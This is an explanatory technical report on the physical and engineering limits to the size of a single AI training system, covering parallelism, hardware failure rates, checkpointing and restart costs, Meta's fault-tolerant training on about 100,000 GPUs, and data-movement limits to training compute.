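# Physical and engineering limits on the size of a single AI training or inference system

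## How a large AI system works and what can limit its size

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. One accelerator is much too slow for a large model. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) is small by current standards. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that a single GPU would need more than three years to train such a model on a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. So engineers connect thousands of accelerators by fast links to work on one job. Recent models have taken 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs.

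Money and chip supply limit how many chips a company can own. Engineering limits how many of those chips can work together as one machine, because parts break, data takes time to travel, and one place can deliver only so much electricity. A company that reaches the limit for one machine might still use more chips by running several machines.

### System, site and project

A *system* is a set of accelerators that work on one job and depend on each other's results. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one such system, in which Meta ran a single training job on 98,000 GPUs.

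A *site* is one data center campus, such as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. The research organization Epoch AI estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts buildings within roughly 10 km of each other as one site, whether or not a network connects them.

A *project* is one organization's whole AI effort. For example, Anthropic's project uses Amazon's campuses at New Carlisle, Madison and Ridgeland as well as SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI.

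A campus with a record number of chips may split them among several jobs and customers. Epoch AI notes that the largest data center may not be the largest training cluster, even if a network connects all its servers. A training cluster can also span several campuses. Epoch AI called this uncommon as of June 2026, though companies had demonstrated it at scales below the frontier.

### One training step

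Training repeats one short cycle many times. Avesani and colleagues illustrate this cycle with a model similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Their model has about 128 million parameters, so a complete copy fits on one GPU. The example uses eight GPUs, each with its own copy, and a batch (the data for one step) of 524,288 tokens.

1. In the forward pass, each GPU runs its share of the batch, 65,536 tokens, through the model. The model predicts every next token, and a number called the loss measures how far off the predictions are.
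2. In the backward pass, each GPU works back through the layers of the model and computes the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, the direction and size of the change that would affect the loss.
3. In the all-reduce, the GPUs add up their gradients, and every GPU receives the same total. At two bytes per parameter the gradient comes to 256 megabytes.
4. In the weight update, each GPU adjusts its parameters by the same amounts. The eight copies therefore stay identical, and the next step can begin.

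In synchronous training, all accelerators finish a step and combine their results before any of them begins the next, so those that finish early have to wait for the slowest one. A normal step in Meta's system took about 20 seconds.

The all-reduce links the machines, and the method used determines how much data each GPU sends. If every GPU sent its whole gradient to the seven others, each would send 1.8 gigabytes per step. The usual method for large messages is a ring. The GPUs cut the gradient into eight pieces and pass them around a circle, adding as they go, until each GPU holds the finished sum of one piece. The finished pieces then travel around the circle again so that every GPU has all of them. With *p* GPUs and a gradient of size *M*, each GPU sends 2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*, here 448 megabytes.

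By that formula, no GPU ever has to send more than twice the size of the gradient, however many GPUs join the ring. But the number of rounds, 2 × (*p* − 1), rises from 14 for eight GPUs to 1,998 for a thousand, and every round adds a fixed delay. So two properties of a link matter, its bandwidth, or how much data it carries per second, and its latency, or how long the first bit takes to arrive. Engineers can trade one against the other by arranging the GPUs as a tree. A thousand GPUs then need only about 20 rounds, but large messages may overload the links near the root.

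### Four ways to divide the work

The eight GPUs above use *data parallelism*, in which complete copies of the model process different data and then combine their gradients. A *replica* is one copy of the model together with the accelerators that hold it.

Plain data parallelism fails once the model no longer fits on one chip. Training with Adam, a common method for updating the weights, takes 10 bytes of memory per parameter, according to *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of a Google DeepMind online textbook. At that rate, one TPU v5p chip, with 96 gigabytes of memory, has room for about 9 billion parameters, not counting activations, the intermediate results of the computation. One remedy is to let each chip store only a slice of the parameters and fetch the rest just before it needs them. The other is *model parallelism*,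 which splits the work of one copy of the model over several accelerators and comes in three forms.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model between layers. The first GPU holds the first few layers and sends its activations to the next GPU, which holds the layers that follow. In the backward pass, gradients travel in the opposite direction. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, about 50 megabytes cross each boundary in each direction. Because this traffic is modest and goes only to neighboring GPUs, pipelines can use slower links. But each stage sits idle until its input arrives. Engineers shorten these gaps by feeding the batch through in small portions.

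Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the same matrix multiplication, and the GPUs must combine their results before continuing. This takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In the worked example, the GPUs perform a 50-megabyte all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass, whereas data parallelism needs one 256-megabyte all-reduce per step.

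Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks ("experts"), of which each token uses only a few. It places the experts on different GPUs. *DisagMoE* (2026), a paper on training such models, describes two exchanges in each pass in which every GPU may send data to every other. The first sends tokens to their experts, and the second returns the results.

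Of these, tensor parallelism needs the fastest links. By the ring formula, each of the eight GPUs has to send 88 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 59 gigabytes per second, to keep pace with the computation. Austin and colleagues put the bandwidth between separate TPU pods (blocks of up to 8,960 chips with their own direct links) at 6.25 gigabytes per second per chip. At that rate, the same transfer would take 14 milliseconds, more than nine times as long as the computation allows. The two examples concern different hardware, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion does not depend on the details.

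Timing increases the difference further. Nothing else in the backward pass depends on the summed gradients, so the system can exchange them while it continues computing. Basic tensor parallelism can't do this because the next multiplication needs the result of the exchange. Austin and colleagues conclude that for most models, spreading a layer over more than 8 to 16 chips isn't worthwhile, even with the fast links inside a pod.

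Large training systems therefore combine the methods and arrange them by distance. Tensor parallelism usually stays inside a server, where dedicated links join the GPUs. Pipelines run between servers, and data parallelism spans the longest distances. This order matters because latency rises with distance. Salpekar and colleagues report that latency in Meta's network is 7 times as high between racks in the same zone as within one rack, 15 times as high between zones of a building, and 30 times as high between buildings. Meta kept each replica inside one building and sent only the gradients between buildings.

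It might seem that a company could now add replicas forever. But if the batch stays the same size, each additional chip leaves less computation for all the others, while the gradient they have to exchange stays as large as before. At some point the exchange takes longer than the computation that should hide it. Austin and colleagues derive the condition for avoiding this:

*B*/*X* > *C*/*W*

Here *B* is the number of tokens in the batch, *X* the number of chips, *C* the operations a chip performs per second and *W* the bandwidth of its links in bytes per second. For the TPU v5p, the right-hand side, which is the minimum number of tokens per chip, is about 2,550, or 850 if the exchange uses the links in all three directions of the chip grid. At 850 tokens per chip, a batch of 40 million tokens, the size reported for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, could occupy about 47,000 chips. Adding tensor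 parallelism lowers the minimum to roughly 100 tokens per chip, so the same batch could occupy many more chips, though still a limited number.

Increasing the batch size lets a training run use more chips, but the benefit shrinks as the batch grows. A larger batch mostly makes the gradient less noisy, so once the noise is nearly gone, more data per step adds little. The *critical batch size* is the point beyond which a larger batch saves few further steps. A company can go past it, but the extra chips will then add very little progress.

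### Why it matters that the machines depend on each other

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, doesn't change the weights, so there are no gradients to combine and each replica can answer a request independently. A large model still has to spread over several GPUs, and *Charon* (2026), a paper on simulating both training and inference, lists the same forms of parallelism for both. The GPUs within a replica depend on one another, but they need not depend on other replicas. When they don't, each replica is a separate system.

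Suppose 1,000 machines fail independently and each is ready 99.9% of the time. If they serve requests separately, an average of 999 are available, so the operator loses 0.1% of its capacity. If they form one synchronous system, all of them must be ready at once, which happens only about 37% of the time (0.999^1000). With 10,000 machines, that falls to about 0.005%.

More reliable machines help, but the reliability required of each rises quickly with their number. For 1,000 machines to be ready together 99% of the time, each must be ready 99.999% of the time. Making the machines less dependent on one another also helps. If the operator splits them into ten groups of 100, and the other groups keep running when one stops, about 90% of the capacity remains available on average.

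Real training systems do better than 37%, because operators keep spare machines and swap them in. The time they lose depends on how often something breaks and how long the repair takes. The *mean time between failures*, the average running time between interruptions, is roughly inversely proportional to the number of parts. If each machine fails on average once every 1,000 days, a system of 1,000 machines fails about once a day. After a failure, a synchronous run goes back to its last *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the training state, and repeats the work done since then.

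*Goodput* is the share of allocated machine time spent on useful steps, and Meta reports a similar measure as effective training time. *Utilization* is the arithmetic a system performs for the model as a share of its chips' theoretical maximum. A system can run for a month without interruption and still reach a utilization of only 50%.

### Four limits

The first limit is failures, because one failed part can stop an entire synchronous system. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that the interval between failures is 18 minutes for a system with 100,000 GPUs.

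The inequality above reflects the limit imposed by data movement. Adding chips shortens the computation in each step but not the data exchange, so beyond some size the additional chips mostly wait.

The power available at one site can also limit a system's size. A site must supply *IT power*, the capacity that the computing equipment needs, plus enough to cover cooling and electrical losses. The total is its *facility power*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts facility power at typically 1.3 times IT power and compares the power demand of a one-gigawatt site to that of about a million American homes.

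A company can get around a local power shortage by spreading a system over several sites. However, long links add latency, and bandwidth is scarcer between campuses than inside a building. Some of the latency is unavoidable because light in optical fiber travels only about 200 km per millisecond.

Failures and data movement limit the size of a system, power limits the size of a site, and distance matters only when a system spans more than one site. None of these four limits applies directly to a project, because a project can add a second system somewhere else. It loses less by doing so if its work can be divided between the systems.

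### The present scale

Epoch AI compares sites in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 GPU. Epoch AI's *Methodology* bases the conversion on peak 8-bit arithmetic speed, so a newer chip counts as more than one unit and a site's figure can differ from its number of chips.

In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents at Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, to about 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. The trend rests on only ten observations, most of them estimates. When Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors, growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, with a central estimate of 3.3. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also found rapid growth in an older data series, with the performance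 of the leading AI supercomputers doubling every nine months.

Colossus 2 is now the largest site, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's latest table, but that is still a small share of the world's total. In late March 2026, the largest site was New Carlisle, with about 690,000, or about 3.4% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

Training runs may outgrow these campuses. In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if the trend held. Colossus 2 would supply about three fifths of that. As of June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027.

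## Meta's training on 32,000 and 100,000 GPUs: how failures grow with size

The failure rate of a single GPU determines how often a whole synchronous system stops. If one GPU runs for *m* hours on average between failures, and GPUs fail independently, then a system of *N* GPUs runs for *M* hours between failures, where

*M* = *m*/*N*

Meta's training of Llama 3 gives an early measurement of *m*. Meta trained the largest model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Multiplying that interval by the number of GPUs gives about 50,000 hours between interruptions for a single GPU, or nearly six years. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, a 2024 analysis by Erben and Erdil, uses this figure throughout. At the same rate, a system of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 30 minutes.

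*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) checked the formula against 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with a combined 24,000 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. Jobs on eight GPUs averaged 47.7 days between failures. From that, the formula predicts an average of 8.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, and the measured average was 7.9 hours. The largest jobs in the data used about 4,000 GPUs, so the formula's predictions for 100,000 GPUs are extrapolations.

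The value of *m* also changes over time. On the larger cluster, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to about 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day within a year. A driver bug caused most of the failures in late 2023, and faulty network links on a few servers caused a spike in the summer of 2024. Failures are also not fully independent, because some servers fail repeatedly. Meta identified 40 of these servers, and removing them cut the failure rate of jobs with more than 512 GPUs from 14% to 4%. A forecast for a large system therefore depends heavily on which machines and months were used to measure the rate.

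### How often to save

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work that a run has to repeat after a failure, but it takes time away from training. If each save costs *c* seconds and the run saves every *t* seconds, the share of time lost is approximately

*L* = *c*/*t* + *t*/(2*M*)

Here *c*/*t* is the time spent saving, and *t*/(2*M*) is the repeated work, because a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when both parts are equal, which happens at

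*t* = √(2*cM*)

Engineers call this the Young-Daly rule, after two researchers who published versions of it in 1974 and 2006.

Epoch AI applies the rule to Llama 3. The model has 405 billion parameters, and training stores three numbers of four bytes each for every parameter, so a checkpoint holds 4,860 gigabytes. Meta's storage could write 2 terabytes per second, so a save takes 2.43 seconds. The time between failures was about 11,000 seconds. The best interval between saves is √(2 × 2.43 × 11,000), or 231 seconds. Saving takes 1.05% of the time and repeated work another 1.05%, for a total loss of 2.1%.

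This calculation leaves out restart time. If restarting takes *R* seconds, the run loses a further *R*/*M* of its time, however often it saves. For Llama 3, five-minute restarts would have taken another 2.7% of the run's time, more than saving and repeated work combined.

Slow saves can waste just as much time. Kokolis and colleagues estimated that, with restarts included, a job on 12,000 GPUs of their less reliable cluster could spend 90% of its time on useful work only if saves took about 10 seconds or the failure rate fell from 6.5 to about 1 per 1,000 servers per day.

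### The run on 32,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues report an effective training time of 95% to 97% for a later recurring training job at Meta, which ran on about 32,000 GPUs, twice as many as Llama 3 used. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual for this generation, the job was interrupted once every 2.6 hours on average, and the lost 3% to 5% amounts to roughly five to eight minutes per interruption.

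Meta recorded 678 unexpected interruptions and attributed 78% of them to hardware.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| PCIe devices (parts connected inside a server) | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating-system kernel faults | 39 | 5.8% |
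| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Other or unknown | 20 | 2.9% |

The ranking of failure causes had changed since Meta's previous version of the job. Faulty GPU computation had been the most common cause until Meta fixed particular failure modes and began removing malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. PCIe problems had previously been negligible. A firmware bug in the drives also caused failures. The larger run was more reliable per server partly because Meta had learned from earlier failures, but new hardware and software also introduced new ones.

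Communication timeouts are difficult to diagnose because one stuck GPU keeps thousands of others waiting, and the GPU that reports the timeout may be healthy. Meta built a tool that traces which GPUs are waiting for which until it finds the one holding up the others. In about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, the tool identified the correct server 97.8% of the time. A full analysis takes less than five seconds, even with 32,000 GPUs.

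### Wrong results without a crash

Most of the failures in the table are noticed because they stop the run. In *silent data corruption*, however, a chip computes a wrong result and reports no error. The all-reduce then adds the wrong numbers to the sum that every replica uses to update its weights, and the next checkpoint may save the corrupted weights.

Meta traced its 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption to seven servers. The investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of the model's 2 trillion jumped above 10 million. Engineers worked out which server had held those parameters and found the fault there. Meta has since built a test that runs the same training steps on the same data with all sources of randomness removed. Healthy servers must produce identical checkpoints, so any difference indicates a faulty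 server.

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) studied what such faults do to a model. Their causes include manufacturing defects that factory tests miss and circuits that wear out with age. The researchers, several of them at Nvidia, simulated defects in the H100's circuit design and recorded the errors each one produced. They then injected errors of these kinds into 7,664 training runs, with one faulty GPU at a time. Training usually tolerated rare errors, but with some circuits and number formats even a moderate error rate made it diverge (the model stopped learning and got worse). Errors in the gradients of the weights are especially harmful because they enter the model permanently.

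Other large runs have also had silent corruption. Tyagi and colleagues cite six interruptions from it during 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. These numbers are small next to 419 interruptions, but finding the cause of each event takes a long time.

### Restarting 100,000 GPUs

Larger systems fail more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues timed each part of a restart at several system sizes.

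Finding replacement hardware can take up to five minutes if Meta stops the whole job, returns all its GPUs to the company's internal cloud and requests them again. Keeping a few spare GPUs avoids most of this delay.

The GPUs must then open connections to each other through NCCL, Nvidia's communication library. This took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, even though Meta had modified the library to start faster. Connecting six times as many GPUs therefore took almost twelve times as long. The time needed to start the training software, check the hardware and load the checkpoint stayed about the same as the number of GPUs grew.

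Finally, the first step after a restart takes several minutes instead of the normal 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and prepare the data. The individual timings are rough because experiments at this scale use too many GPUs for Meta to repeat them and average out the noise.

Altogether, restarting about 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for training, so the effective training time is 44%. The 100,000 GPUs would then do as much useful work as 44,000 that never fail. Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs did the work of about 31,000, so tripling the size of the system would have increased useful work by a little over 40%.

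Even 44% is too high, because it accounts for restart time but not repeated work. If the run saved a checkpoint every four minutes, each failure would waste another two minutes on average, and effective training time would drop to 33%.

### Keeping the other replicas running

When a part fails, Meta's Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism (FT-HSDP) restarts only the replica that contains it. In the full-scale test, 98,304 H100 GPUs formed 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, spread over four buildings.

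Standard communication software makes this difficult. NCCL must be given all participants at the start, and it lets the GPUs control the exchange, although GPUs are poorly suited to complicated decisions such as which errors to retry and which participants to drop. Meta therefore wrote a fault-tolerant all-reduce in which ordinary processors (CPUs) track the participants and handle errors, while the GPUs still move the data. Replicas exchange only gradients with one another, so Meta had to replace only that step and could keep NCCL inside each replica. With 256-megabyte messages and 16 participants, the new all-reduce moved 41.25 gigabytes per second, compared with 41.17 for NCCL.

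A failure and recovery then proceed as follows.

1. In a normal step, each GPU exchanges gradients with the GPUs that hold the same position in the other replicas.
2. When a GPU fails, its partners in the other replicas wait for data that never comes. After 60 seconds they give up.
3. Within each surviving replica, the lead GPU asks the others whether they finished the exchange. If all of them did, the replica updates its weights and moves on. Otherwise it discards the gradients and tries the step again.
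4. The survivors connect to each other in a smaller ring and continue training with 11 replicas.
5. Meanwhile, the failed replica gets replacement hardware and restarts by itself.
6. Suppose that it is ready when the other replicas are about to begin step 100. While they compute that step, it copies their weights and optimizer state as they stood at the end of step 99. When they exchange gradients, it contributes a gradient of zero.

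Adding zero doesn't change the sum, but the all-reduce also delivers the sum to the recovering replica. That replica applies the same update as the others, so all 12 begin step 101 with identical weights. Without this trick, the recovering replica would always be a step behind when it finished copying, unless the others waited for it. A replica that missed an update in the third step above can catch up in the same way.

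Copying avoids a wait only if it takes less time than a training step, so Meta's recovering GPUs fetch the data directly from the memory of healthy servers, which share the load evenly. Meta still needs checkpoints in permanent storage in case the whole system goes down, but it writes them only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. A fully synchronous run that failed every 18 minutes would have to save more often.

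Using more, smaller replicas would reduce the loss from each failure. But every replica must hold the complete model and its training state, so smaller replicas need more memory per GPU. Meta chose 10 to 20 replicas and moved part of the training state to CPU memory.

#### From 44% to 80%

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that with FT-HSDP a failure stops the whole system for only 3 minutes instead of 10. For the other 7 minutes of the repair, 11 of the 12 replicas keep working. With a failure every 18 minutes, effective training time becomes

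(8 + 7 × 11/12)/18 = 80%

The published formula has 11/18 where 11/12 belongs, which would give 68%, but the stated result of 80% is right for 12 replicas.

The 3-minute figure is more doubtful. When Meta shut down a replica on purpose, the system took about three minutes to detect the failure and repeat the interrupted step. The other replicas lost about 100 more seconds when that replica rejoined, bringing the total to nearly five minutes. With these measured stalls, the formula gives about 72%.

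A bug that Meta later fixed caused 45 seconds of the delay. Another 45 seconds came from a mechanism that prevents sudden changes in power use when all GPUs stop at once, and Meta found a way to avoid this delay too. With both corrections, the two delays would total a little over three minutes, but Meta had not yet repeated the test because the GPUs were no longer available. The 80% is therefore projected from one short experiment rather than measured over weeks of training.

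In that experiment, each GPU performed about 450 trillion operations per second, the same as without FT-HSDP, so the protection doesn't noticeably slow the GPUs as long as nothing fails. When 11 replicas remained, their GPUs ran just as fast.

#### Does the model turn out as well?

While a replica is offline, each training step uses less data. Meta used only 256 GPUs to test whether this harms the model. It trained mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters per token on 500 billion tokens, and began shutting down replicas after 200 billion tokens. In the harshest setting, it shut down three replicas at a time for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps.

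The models fluctuated more for a while but ended up with about the same loss as those trained without failures, and did about as well on four separate test sets, including code and mathematics. The fluctuations shrank when Meta reduced the learning rate (the size of each weight update) in proportion to the square root of the share of healthy replicas.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The model in the 98,304-GPU test had several trillion parameters and a different design, and the test was too short to reveal a gradual loss of quality. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that the extrapolation is questionable, but they point out that almost nobody can afford to train such a model twice for comparison, and that developers routinely choose settings in small experiments for the same reason.

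### Is 18 minutes the right interval?

The 44% and 80% figures both depend on a rate of one failure every 18 minutes, and the origin of that rate is unclear. Salpekar and colleagues describe it in one place as an estimate from their studies and in another as production data. Their experiment on 98,304 GPUs can't confirm the rate, because Meta induced the failure.

Meta's own run on 32,000 GPUs implies a much longer interval between interruptions. At that run's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. In the older A100 data, the failure rate differs between two clusters. Kokolis and colleagues used the larger cluster's rate to project a failure every 0.23 hours for 131,072 GPUs, which corresponds to one every 18 minutes for 100,000. The smaller cluster had 2.34 failures per 1,000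 servers per day, almost the same rate as the newer 32,000-GPU run.

The table shows what each rate would mean for 100,000 GPUs, assuming Meta's 10-minute restart for synchronous training and its projected 3-minute stall for FT-HSDP. It doesn't count repeated work.

| Source of the rate | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Time between failures | Synchronous training | FT-HSDP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
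| Meta's 32,000-GPU run | 2.3 | 50 min | 80% | 93% |
| Smaller A100 cluster, Kokolis and colleagues | 2.34 | 49 min | 80% | 93% |
| Llama 3 | 3.8 | 30 min | 67% | 88% |
| 100,000-GPU figure, Salpekar and colleagues | 6.4 | 18 min | 44% | 80% |
| Larger A100 cluster, Kokolis and colleagues | 6.5 | 18 min | 44% | 80% |

If 100,000 GPUs were as reliable as the 32,000 were, ordinary synchronous training would reach the same 80% that Meta reports for FT-HSDP. The new method would still reduce a tolerable loss to a small one, but the system would be practical without it.

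The larger system might fail more often per server, because new hardware often has a break-in period with more failures and a system in four buildings needs network equipment that a smaller one doesn't. Eighteen minutes may well be realistic for the first months of a new cluster. It looks pessimistic for a cluster that engineers have had time to debug, since Meta has already operated 32,000 GPUs at little more than a third of that failure rate.

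### Do failures set a maximum size?

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that hardware failures would not limit the size of training runs in practice. It estimated how large a system can become before saving a checkpoint takes as long as the average time between failures. If each save takes 2.5 seconds and there is one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, the two times are equal at about 70 million GPUs.

Saving to the memory of other GPUs would raise the limit further. If each GPU sends its 4 gigabytes of training state to four others at 50 gigabytes per second, a save takes 0.32 seconds, and the limit becomes about 560 million GPUs. With several copies, a failure is very unlikely to destroy them all. For a 60-day run on 1,000 GPUs, Epoch AI estimates that all copies would be lost once in 533 runs with two copies, and once in 2.3 billion runs with three. A model large enough to justify millions of GPUs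 would need bigger checkpoints, but the system would also have more links to send them over. Allowing for that, the calculated limits rise into the billions and beyond.

However, a run would hardly progress at these sizes, so a company would stop adding GPUs long before reaching them. By the Young-Daly formula, saving checkpoints and repeating lost work take 10% of the time at about 360,000 GPUs if each save takes 2.5 seconds, or at about 2.8 million if each save takes 0.32 seconds.

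Leaving out restart time matters much more. Epoch AI estimates in a note that loading Llama 3's state from storage would take about five minutes, but doesn't include this when calculating the limit. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a five-minute restart is as long as the interval between failures at 600,000 GPUs. With the ten minutes Meta measured, restarts take as long as that interval at 300,000 GPUs. The true number of GPUs would be lower still, because restarts take longer as the system grows.

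Given this objection, Epoch AI's conclusion can hold only if the system doesn't restart as a whole. Epoch AI expects spare servers to stand ready and load their state from the memory of other GPUs, which is how Meta's recovering replicas load theirs. But the part of a restart that grew with size was reconnecting the GPUs, not loading their state, and Meta had to redesign the all-reduce so that healthy replicas didn't have to reconnect. Failures therefore limit a system in which everything stops and reconnects, probably to a few hundred thousand GPUs. The limit is much higher for a system whose replicas can continue without each other, but nobody has measured it.

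Spare hardware is a smaller concern. For a million GPUs, Epoch AI expects about 20 server failures an hour. If a replacement takes a day, 480 spare servers are enough, or about 0.4% of the total. The reserve has to be larger when one failure can disable a larger block of hardware. *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* (Vasudev and Pichika, 2026) describes how Google Cloud plans for this with its Ironwood TPUs. A pod has 9,216 chips in 144 blocks of 64, and a single failed chip or link makes its block unusable for a job that needs complete blocks. Google expects at least 130 blocks to be fully working 95% of the time, so a job that needs this level of certainty should use no more than 8,320 chips. Customers can use the remaining 10% for smaller jobs.

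Faster recovery could also raise the limit. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites figures from 19 large jobs at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in which about 23% of failures required only a restart on the same hardware. For such failures, the paper's system keeps the model in memory and prepares a second process in advance, so training can resume without loading a checkpoint or repeating finished steps. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs with one such failure every 10 minutes, more than 95% of the time went to useful training. The real tests used at most 72 GPUs, though, and the method doesn't help when hardware needs replacing.

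#### Simulations of 600,000 GPUs

*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated training on 600,000 H100 GPUs, six times as many as in Meta's larger system. It extrapolated from Llama 3's failure rate to get one failure every five minutes, and assumed that a full restart takes an hour. Under these conditions, training with checkpoints alone barely advanced.

One conventional remedy is replication, in which several groups of GPUs compute the gradient for the same data so that the result is not lost if one group fails. With three copies, every group has three times as much to compute. SPARe also gives each group several portions of the data, but a group normally computes only the first portion on its list. When a group fails, the software reorders the other groups' lists so that together they still cover all the data with as little extra work as possible.

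In the simulations, training with SPARe took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as a run without failures, depending on how many groups the GPUs formed. Training with replication took 3.9 to 6.1 times as long. Even with SPARe, 600,000 GPUs would do only as much work as 205,000 to 256,000 GPUs that never fail.

SPARe needs some of this extra computation because it computes the gradient for the full batch in every step, whereas Meta's system uses a smaller batch while a replica is missing. If Meta's accuracy results hold for large models, most of the extra computation is unnecessary.

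Lee and colleagues assume that a full restart takes one hour, which matches Meta's 10 minutes scaled up in proportion to the number of GPUs. That may be too long, because Meta found such growth only in the connection time. They also assume that the surviving groups can reconnect in a tenth of a second, whereas Meta's stood idle for about three minutes after a failure. With a failure every five minutes, pauses that long would take up more than half of the time. The simulation is good evidence that SPARe beats replication under the same conditions, but weak evidence of how well a real system of 600,000 GPUs would run.

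A company with 600,000 GPUs could also divide them into six separate runs of 100,000. At Llama 3's failure rate, each run would fail every 30 minutes and restart without interrupting the others. With 10-minute restarts, the six runs would do as much work as about 400,000 GPUs that never failed, before subtracting repeated work. That is far more than SPARe achieves in the simulations, but the company would be training six models instead of one very large one.

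## The data-movement calculation: how large one training run can be

Even if no chips failed, a training run couldn't grow without limit. Adding chips divides the computation further, but the chips then have to exchange more data, and some of the work can only happen in sequence. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a run can become before these problems stop its growth.

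The size of a run is measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The calculation assumes a three-month run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Utilization drops above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP because the chips spend so much time waiting for data. Above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips could finish the run in three months.

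Both limits come from theory, since testing them would take millions of GPUs. The calculation treats a language model as a stack of blocks, each with two large matrix multiplications, because these account for most of the arithmetic.

### What each way of dividing the work has to move

The table gives the total data that the GPUs exchange in one training step. *P* is the number of parameters, *B* the batch size in tokens and *L* the number of blocks. A token travels between blocks as a list of *w* numbers, which expands to *f* numbers inside a block. The method divides the work into *n* parts.

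| Method | Numbers exchanged per step |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2*P*(*n* − 1) |
| Tensor parallelism (for large *n*) | about 8*BL*√(*wfn*) |
| Pipeline parallelism | 2*Bw*(*n* − 1) |
| Expert parallelism | 2*Bw*(*L* − 1)(*n* − 1)/*n* |

Pipeline and expert parallelism require little data movement, and one transfer can serve both, because a token on its way to the next pipeline stage can go directly to its next expert. Tensor parallelism requires a lot, but its traffic grows only with the square root of *n* if the GPUs divide each matrix by both rows and columns.

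If the batch size stays the same, doubling the number of replicas halves each GPU's arithmetic but leaves its gradient traffic unchanged. Using four times as many GPUs for tensor parallelism cuts each GPU's arithmetic to a quarter, but the data it exchanges only to half. In both cases, each GPU does half as much arithmetic for each number it moves.

Using all the methods together delays the problem. If network traffic were the only concern, the best way to use 16 times as many GPUs would be to double the replicas, double the pipeline stages and quadruple the tensor parallelism. Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, used 64 replicas with 8 pipeline stages and 8-way tensor parallelism on 4,096 GPUs.

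### The smallest piece worth giving to a chip

Small matrix multiplications are inefficient even inside a single GPU. Multiplying two square matrices with *k* rows each takes 2*k*³ operations, while the GPU has to read or write 3*k*² numbers. Halving *k* therefore cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. An H100 can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and its memory moves 3.35 terabytes per second. Below about 900 rows, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

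Networks are slower than memory, so the pieces have to be much larger when GPUs exchange results. The slowest links are those between servers, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a server with eight GPUs as a single unit. Suppose it holds a piece of each weight matrix with *s* rows and *s* columns, and processes *m* tokens at a time. For each portion of *m* tokens it performs two multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which takes 12*s*²*m* operations. It also receives 8*sm* numbers from other servers. If *C* is the number of operations it performs per second and *W* the number of values it can receive per second, communication takes no longer than computation when

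8*sm*/*W* ≤ 12*s*²*m*/*C*

which simplifies to

*s* ≥ 2*C*/(3*W*)

The number of tokens cancels out, so a larger portion doesn't help. An H100 server has *C* = 7.9 × 10¹⁵ and *W* = 2 × 10¹¹ with 16-bit numbers, so *s* must be at least 26,400.

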